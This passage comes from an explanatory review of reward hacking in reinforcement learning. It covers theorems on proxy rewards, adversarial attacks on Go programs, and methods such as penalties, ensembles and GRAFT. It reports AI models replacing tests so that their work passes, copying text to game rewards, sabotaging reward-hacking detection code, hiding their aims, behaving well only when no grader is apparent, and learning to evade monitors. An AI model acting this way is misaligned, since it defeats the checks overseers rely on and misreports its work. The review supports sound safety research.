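| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. It then falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, total value eventually drops below any level you choose, whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing benefits or rising costs. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the omitted attribute can't fall below zero, so the loss is small.

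The theorem also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. This is sometimes realistic, as when an answer of limited length has less room for explanation because it has to mention every item in a rubric. But lowering some other omitted attribute may free nothing, and then the policy has no reason to lower it. The theorem also covers only proxies that leave out an attribute completely, whereas most learned reward models probably give some weight to most things that labelers care about, even if the weights are wrong. The result no longer holds if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people revise the proxy often enough.

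### How much information does a safe reward need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy reward must convey about people's preferences for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, meaning the whole course of events, such as everything that happens while a coding agent maintains a company's software. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

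To define a catastrophe, they compare two ways of acting without knowing what people want:

- **Acting without knowledge or aims.** An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected true reward from a policy chosen in ignorance of both the environment and people's preferences is V₀.
- **Pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill.** An agent that rearranges the world to suit a random reward function will probably destroy much of what people value. The best expected true reward from this is V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄. Marklund and colleagues expect both to be close to zero.

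In the paper's model, the safety threshold V† lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic, so the danger comes from competence. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that changed the code at random would probably never get a change accepted.

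The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's performance reaches the safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and the KL divergence between two such coins is

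KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits (the logarithm is base 2).

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy scores highest. For the agent to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the million groups. Raising the chance of this from 1% to 50% in each group takes 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

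| V̄ + σ̄/2 | KL factor | Total if p is one in 1,000 | Total if p is one in a million | Total if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 bits | 9,000 bits | 9.0 million bits | 9.0 billion bits |

Making safe outcomes 10,000 times rarer only quadruples the requirement, while making outcomes 1,000 times harder to attain multiplies it by 1,000.

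A human comparison has two possible results, so it supplies at most one bit, and less if the labels are noisy. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as you would expect if each independently mislabeled 16% of pairs. At that error rate, a comparison would supply at most 0.36 bits, and 2.3 million bits would take about 6.4 million comparisons. Meta collected over a million for Llama 2. A large developer could afford 6.4 million comparisons at a dollar each, but an attainability of one in a billion would require 6.4 billion. Nobody has measured attainability for a real agent, so we don't know which case applies.

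Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement for their coding agent, supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome takes far less information than describing a particular one, unless almost none are safe. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte at V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

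### How realistic are the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad provides no information about any other. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who objects to an agent disabling one safety alarm probably objects to it disabling the next. Aouad and colleagues' limit on what preference data can achieve relies on a similar assumption and has the same weakness.

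A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into cells. Rewards are equal within a cell and independent between cells, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if the outcomes in a cell are all attainable in the same environments, the cell is no more attainable than any one of those outcomes.

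That is plausible for narrow cells but not for broad ones. An agent can almost always do nothing and leave people to carry on as before. If all the outcomes in which it does so count as one cell, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. With a bound that low, the theorem doesn't show that a safe reward is hard to specify, though specifying one may still be hard.

The theorem also assumes that how good an outcome is doesn't affect whether the agent can attain it, or vice versa. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Laws and security measures make some harmful outcomes harder to reach, while in a competitive market a harmful shortcut may be easier than honest work.

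The information in the proxy can come from sources other than human comparisons. Developers build reward models from language models, which were trained on large amounts of text about what people like, fear and forbid. This information also counts toward the bound. Even a small language model's parameters take up more space than 2.3 billion bits, which is about 290 megabytes. Storage therefore matters less than how much of a reward model's knowledge is about people's preferences and whether its scores reflect that knowledge.

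The bound is weaker for an ordinary chatbot. Given one fixed prompt, a language model can produce any text, so every outcome has an attainability of 1 and the bound is only 2.3 bits. With a million equally likely prompts, no combination of prompt and answer has an attainability above one in a million, and the bound is again 2.3 million bits. But this higher bound holds only if nothing learned from one prompt applies to another, and reward models do generalise between prompts. The theorem better describes an agent that acts for a long time in an unfamiliar environment and is rewarded for results.

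The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the agent optimises it fully, so it doesn't cover a proxy that developers keep updating. Full optimisation is an idealisation, because developers usually stop training early, penalise distance from a base policy and then deploy the model with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen model is safe. It isn't explicitly maximising anything, but some researchers worry that it could behave as if it were.

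They also prove that limited optimisation can help. Their limited agent maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over policies and P₀ is spread evenly over the best policies available without any information. This has the same form as KL-penalised training, with λ as 1/β. They show that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give better results than V₀, provided that the policies in P₀ are not always equally good in practice.

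Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It is encouraging but weak, because it establishes only that a suitable proxy exists. A given reward model may not be suitable, and the law provides no way to find λ. In Wahi's example of a reward model that overrates the most common output, every amount of optimisation made the policy worse.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

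Experiments with the board game Go show that a reward model can be unsafe even when it is more capable than its policy, although these theorems might suggest otherwise. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. This took 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

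The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo includes a neural network that estimates its chance of winning from any position. This network is a learned scorer, much like a reward model. For most of these games its estimate was above 99%, often collapsing only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned this strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

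Giving KataGo more computation helped but didn't solve the problem. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move and 72% when KataGo examined ten million, a search that can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on positions from the attack.** KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. The researchers then retrained the adversary with 8% as much computation as the defence had used, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.
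- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the latest one, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Another new adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program based on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. It lost 78% of games to an adversary that used the ring strategy.

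Defending Go programs against a known attack was easy, but none of the defences stopped new attacks. Go should also have been a favourable case for defence, because the rules define winning exactly, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs play far better than any human.

So a larger or stronger reward model isn't automatically robust. Even a policy no more capable than its reward model can learn to exploit it by training against it for long enough, as happens in reinforcement learning when the reward model is frozen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exploitation happens mainly because the policy has more capacity than the reward model.

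However, the adversary had no chance of beating KataGo by playing well, so training could reward only exploits. A language model can also earn reward by giving good answers, and a KL penalty usually restrains it. The adversary's training was also designed to find weaknesses, and it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger verifier wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as a weaker one. Greater strength therefore seems to make errors rarer and harder to find without eliminating them.

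### How serious could the failures be?

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and designers could usually fix the reward once they noticed the problem. The theorems don't show whether this will continue, because a fall in true reward could mean anything from padded answers to a disaster.

A model that learns to cheat may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks that allowed such cheating. The rewards it exploited came from automatic checks, not a learned reward model. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and hide its aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking,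 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated.

Anthropic later trained a larger model on 80 environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, this model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key. It seemed well behaved when no grader was apparent, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. In an assessment of real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic also said that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

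Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9, 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview a week later, he said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

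Marklund and colleagues cite *AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, as an example of the opposite view. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person, because developers can inspect its internals, change them directly through training and rerun experiments as often as they like. They also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

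The security incidents of 2026, which happened after the essay was published, count against it to some extent because Anthropic's checks missed the problem. The 2025 experiment supports both sides, because the misconduct spread unexpectedly but a simple change to training largely prevented it. Christiano and his critics mainly disagree about whether developers will keep finding such problems while they can still correct them. The theorems can't settle this because they assume that nobody corrects the proxy.

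## What keeps a reward model reliable as its policy improves?

No known method makes a learned reward model safe to optimise without limit, but several delay overoptimisation or make it milder. Some constrain the policy. Others correct the reward model, or use a stronger scorer or an exact check for part of the scoring. A method that fixes one kind of failure often doesn't fix another, and most of the experiments are small.

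### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the outputs that the reward model learned to score, but it doesn't correct the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with KL penalties of several strengths. At any given KL divergence from the base policy, the gold score was about the same regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner and closer to the base policy, so adding one had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

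Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

The tilting formula explains why a KL penalty is a weak guard against rare errors. Under the penalty, an output's probability still grows exponentially with its score. The coverage bound suggests a stricter penalty. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy, the true reward of any policy π is at least

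E_π[r̂] − ε · √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀))

Maximising this guaranteed minimum instead of the proxy reward is a form of pessimism, because it assumes that the reward model is as wrong as the bound allows. A simpler version subtracts (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀) from the expected proxy reward. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now rises in a straight line with its score.

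Suppose the base policy gives a good output 20% of the time, with true and proxy rewards of 2. It gives a flawed output 0.1% of the time, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5. All other outputs score 0 on both.

| Penalty | Good outputs | Flawed outputs | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| KL, β = 0.9 (about the best value) | 64% | 9% | 1.18 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 32% | 65% | −0.01 |
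| Chi-squared, β = 0.4 (about the best value) | 99% | 1% | 1.96 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.08 | 96% | 4% | 1.87 |

The chi-squared penalty gives a better policy here, and setting it five times too weak does little harm. But the example favors the penalty, because the good output is common and the flawed one is rare. The penalty would hold back any rare output, including a good answer that the base policy almost never gives. Pessimism therefore does the most harm when developers want the policy to learn something new. The penalty also can't help if the reward model overrates a common output, as in Wahi's second proxy.

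### Knowing when to stop

If a KL penalty works mainly by stopping training early, developers could stop early without the penalty, but they need to know when. They can't determine this from the proxy reward because it keeps rising. Evaluating each checkpoint with a stronger judge works but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three frontier-model judgments for every criterion and prompt.

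They also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It relies on the fact that a policy can usually satisfy a rubric better when it can read the rubric. Training should teach it to answer that way without the rubric in view. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and drew ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the same policy gave each answer, with and without the rubric:

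Δ = average over answers o of [ℓ(o without rubric) − ℓ(o with rubric)]

If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, Δ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable when the policy can see the rubric. −Δ estimates a per-token KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric, so the expected value of Δ is never above zero. Δ approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had read the rubric. If the policy instead learns tricks that improve only the verifier's score, its answers without the rubric presumably stop getting closer to those it would give with the rubric.

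In the four main runs, Δ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of frontier models. With the weak verifier, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell, while with the strong verifier it kept improving to the end. Δ always peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's reward, whereas the weak verifier's own reward peaked at or near the end of training. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that longer answers did not explain the pattern.

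The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that climb and then level off will be strongly correlated. An error of 100 steps matters when quality peaks around step 200, as HealthBench scores did in one of these runs. Each configuration was run only once, so nobody knows how much the timing varies between runs.

The gap Δ can't reveal a bad rubric either. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges without the rubric mostly preferred the base policy, but Δ was still improving at the final checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training.

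### Collecting new labels on current outputs

Developers can reduce the reward model's error on new outputs by collecting comparisons of those outputs and retraining it. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula predicts how much this should help. One run that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gains d(α − β log d). Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. If every round follows the same formula with the same coefficients, and the distances add up, the total gain is

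k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β·d·log k

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the gain. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.45 and β = 0.15), a single run peaks at d = 7.4 with a gain of 1.11. Covering that distance in two rounds would raise the gain to 1.88, and in four rounds to 2.64. The α term stays the same, so on Gao and colleagues' interpretation, retraining does not reduce the loss from selecting for noise. The formula must fail at some point, because log k grows without limit and a policy's quality cannot.

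Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models were based on language models of 70 and 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a gold model of 7 billion parameters labelled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

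The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the gold scores rose, though for most methods the gains faded after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method. The formula also predicts a rise in gold scores, but a larger one. If four full-length rounds each added as much distance as the first, it would predict four times the gain of one round. The policy may have been too small to improve that much. Some methods also restarted it from the base policy in each round, so the distances from their rounds can't be added together.

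The researchers got much better results when they fitted each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far than when they used only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. One likely reason is that a reward model fitted only to new outputs can lose the information in earlier comparisons, and the policy can then return to an old exploit. Because the pooled dataset keeps growing, each reward model takes more compute to fit than the last.

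Restarting from the base policy each round was the most reliable choice, but it limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A developer who retrains the reward model after noticing a problem may therefore also need to discard the policy.

Retraining helped even though the policy was always larger than its reward model. But the gold model that supplied the labels was about 17 times the size of the policy. The experiment therefore supports retraining when the labels come from a judge more capable than the policy, but it didn't test retraining with only weak labelers. Even with perfect labels, repeated retraining may not produce a robust scorer. The Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence still lost often to new adversaries.

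### Combining several reward models

An ensemble of reward models gets more out of the labels that a developer already has. The reward models see the same data but extrapolate differently, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiplier of 0.5, invented scores show how they differ:

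| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Padded answer that fools one reward model | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Padded answer that fools all five | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

When only one of the five reward models overrates the padded answer, the mean score still favours it, but the two cautious rules reject it. No rule helps when all five overrate it.

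Coste and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

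Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty alone was no better than stopping early, but it can still be useful with a more cautious reward. The ensemble reduces errors that differ between reward models, and the penalty limits how far the policy moves, which keeps it from reaching many of the remaining errors.

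Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy, so their benefit doesn't depend on the policy being much larger than the reward models. Training an ensemble also takes a modest amount of compute, because a developer fine-tunes five copies of one language model instead of pretraining a larger one, but all five must then score every output.

However, reward models that start as copies of one language model share most of what it learned. Coste and colleagues' reward models differed only in the initial values of their scoring layer and the order of their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models varied more, with different pretraining seeds, but still shared shortcuts such as a preference for lists. An ensemble can't detect these shortcuts because its members agree. The gold model may share some of these errors too, so human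 raters would probably find some overoptimisation where the gold model showed none.

### Training on the reward model's own errors

Instead of waiting for the policy to find an error, developers can search for one and add it to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, call their version REFORM. It uses the reward model to guide the search. A policy trained to give good answers writes one token at a time, choosing from its most probable tokens those that lead to a low reward. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that it overrates, they do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences. At each step, the choice for an underrated good answer is the token that minimises

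r(x, y so far) − α · log π(token)

where π is the good policy's probability and α sets how strongly the search favours fluent text. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens if α is positive.)

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for new answers near the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had fitted best, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence. They kept a new answer only if its score reversed the correct order of the pair, then retrained the reward model on the old and new pairs together. This enlarged the dataset by only about 10%, whereas another augmentation method, RRM, made it eight times as large.

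REFORM was tested on reward models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using answers with added padding, repeated harmful phrases, or misspelled or capitalised harmful words. On average, it reduced the loss of accuracy from these changes, except capitalisation. On unchanged answers, the Mistral reward model's accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. Policies trained with the revised reward model were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful.

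REFORM targets gaps in the data, and it finds errors specific to one reward model, which a fixed list of suspected biases would miss. But it searches only text near existing answers, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim it finds every failure. REFORM also assumes that the good policy's answers are good. They checked this assumption with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, both much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. If the generator had been more capable than any available checker, some of the supposed errors might have been correct scores, and training on them would have made the reward model worse.

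### Using a more capable scorer

A more capable scorer makes fewer mistakes for a policy to find. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing the weak verifier greatly reduced exploitation without ending it. Before training, they compared five candidates with the majority vote of their panel on answers from the base policy:

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credit, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, science |
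|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

A verifier's size was a poor guide to its quality. GPT-OSS-20B came close in quality to a model six times its size from the same line, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly gave credit about six times as often as GPT-OSS-20B did. A developer on a limited budget could therefore gain more from testing several cheap verifiers than from paying for the largest one. But these figures describe only the base policy's answers, and a verifier's accuracy can fall as the policy changes. GPT-OSS-20B might be less reliable under optimisation than its agreement rate suggests.

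The experiments with value models suggested that scorers that reason before giving a number can check long answers that a one-pass reward model can't. Reasoning also narrows the gap between the policy and the scorer in computation per answer, but it makes scoring much slower and more computationally demanding. If the scorer writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about a 500-token answer, it generates twice as many tokens as the policy did. Mahmoud and colleagues give cost as one reason developers still use weak verifiers.

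Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) try to improve the reward model through its training data instead. Conventional reward models learn only from labelled comparisons, but their model, GRAM, also learns from unlabelled data and keeps the language model's ability to generate text. This could make a reward model less dependent on which answers labellers compared, but unlabelled text alone can't show which of two unfamiliar answers people would prefer.

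Changing what the scorer is asked to judge can help as much as changing the scorer. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation separately, using either a score for how alarming its findings were or a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both rewards by provoking alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

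Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which gave a more robust reward. They also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. After training, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its audit quality score was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Realism, which they did not reward separately, rose from 4.6 to 14.0. A comparison may be harder to game because a trick that appears in both investigations gives neither an advantage, but it would not stop a trick that makes one investigation look better than the other.

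### Replacing the scorer with an exact check

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with software that compares a final number with the right answer or runs a program against tests. This removes the reward model's mistakes, but the policy can still exploit flaws in the checks.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a given value, using each number once. It returned a program containing the expression and a copy of the test that would check it. The reward depended only on whether the program passed the returned test, so the policy could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule about using each number once, or swap in an easier problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it replaced the test in most of its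 answers.

A test that the policy can't edit would solve this problem. Ward and colleagues had such a test but used it only for evaluation, because they wanted to imitate tasks for which nobody can write a complete test. Many real tasks are like that; for example, a program may pass every test and still be insecure.

Developers sometimes use easily computed approximations when no exact check exists. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, rewarding overlap in wording as a stand-in for language-model judges' criteria. The models learned to copy passages. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, the trained policies' accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the base policy, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. A judge that checks only for support in the source text would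 rate such copying highly.

Nagori found a copying rate of 0.27 after cleaning up the reward, but adding a penalty for bad formatting to stop the gaming raised the rate to 0.99. The experiment used six matched seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Copying did less harm when the policy stated an answer first, because the output still contained that answer. Even when known answers can't supply the whole reward, testing a policy on a sample of them can expose a failure that the proxy reward doesn't reveal.

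### When the scorer stays weaker than the policy

New labels and adversarial examples help only if someone can tell which output is better. In the experiments on retraining and ensembles, a gold model larger than the policy made that judgment. If the policy is more capable than every available judge, the judges may repeat their old mistakes when they compare new outputs. A larger reward model fitted to those comparisons would learn the mistakes more accurately.

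A strong model can sometimes do better than its weak teacher, however. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test of this called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model demonstrates what it considers ideal outputs, a stronger model trains on them, and researchers measure how well the stronger model then performs. A common measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

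share recovered = (strong model with weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct teaching − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the teacher's demonstrations and 90% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. This can happen when the strong model already knows how to do the task and the demonstrations only have to show it which task to do.

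Success on this test would not guarantee success in reinforcement learning. A model that imitates fixed demonstrations encounters the teacher's errors only as often as the teacher makes them, and can treat many of them as noise. But a policy optimised against a weak reward model generates its own outputs, and training moves it towards those the reward model overrates. Measuring the share recovered also requires correct answers, which developers lack when nobody can judge the policy's work.

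Another approach is to help the weak judge. In debate, for instance, models argue over an answer in front of a judge, so an opponent may point out a flaw that the judge would miss. According to its title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that this helps when an AI judge supplies the reward. Ward and colleagues cite the same paper for evidence that policies can trick a judge by impersonating it. Assistance makes the judge stronger, but the policy still gains by deceiving it because the judge remains part of the reward.

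Some of the other remedies don't require a judge stronger than the policy. KL and chi-squared penalties use only the policy's probabilities, and so does the self-internalisation gap. The gap might become more informative as the policy gets better at following a rubric. An ensemble of weak reward models can still reveal errors that its members don't share. But penalties also discourage good new answers, which are the main reason for training a policy beyond its judge's ability.

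Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, uses a weak monitor but keeps it out of the reward. If developers penalise what a monitor detects, the policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, making the monitor less useful as training continues, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in a summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

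GRAFT adds two sets of neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to a language model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When the monitor flags an output as cheating, training updates only the forget neurons. Otherwise it updates both sets. The model also trains with the forget neurons switched off, on a separate task where cheating is impossible, so that it learns to work without them. After training, developers delete the forget neurons. Cheating earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so the policy gains nothing by hiding it.

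In the arithmetic task, the monitor detected only replaced tests. A penalty eliminated those, but the policy then removed the rule about using each number once in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the forget neurons. This included cheating that the monitor could not detect, probably because a policy that already earns full reward by replacing the test has little to gain from finding another way to cheat. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible.

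Ward and colleagues used simple rules as monitors and chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and only tasks with a single response. They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of that cheating was labelled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. GRAFT can also remove useful skills along with the cheating, and it fails if the cheating a monitor detects has too little in common with the cheating it misses.
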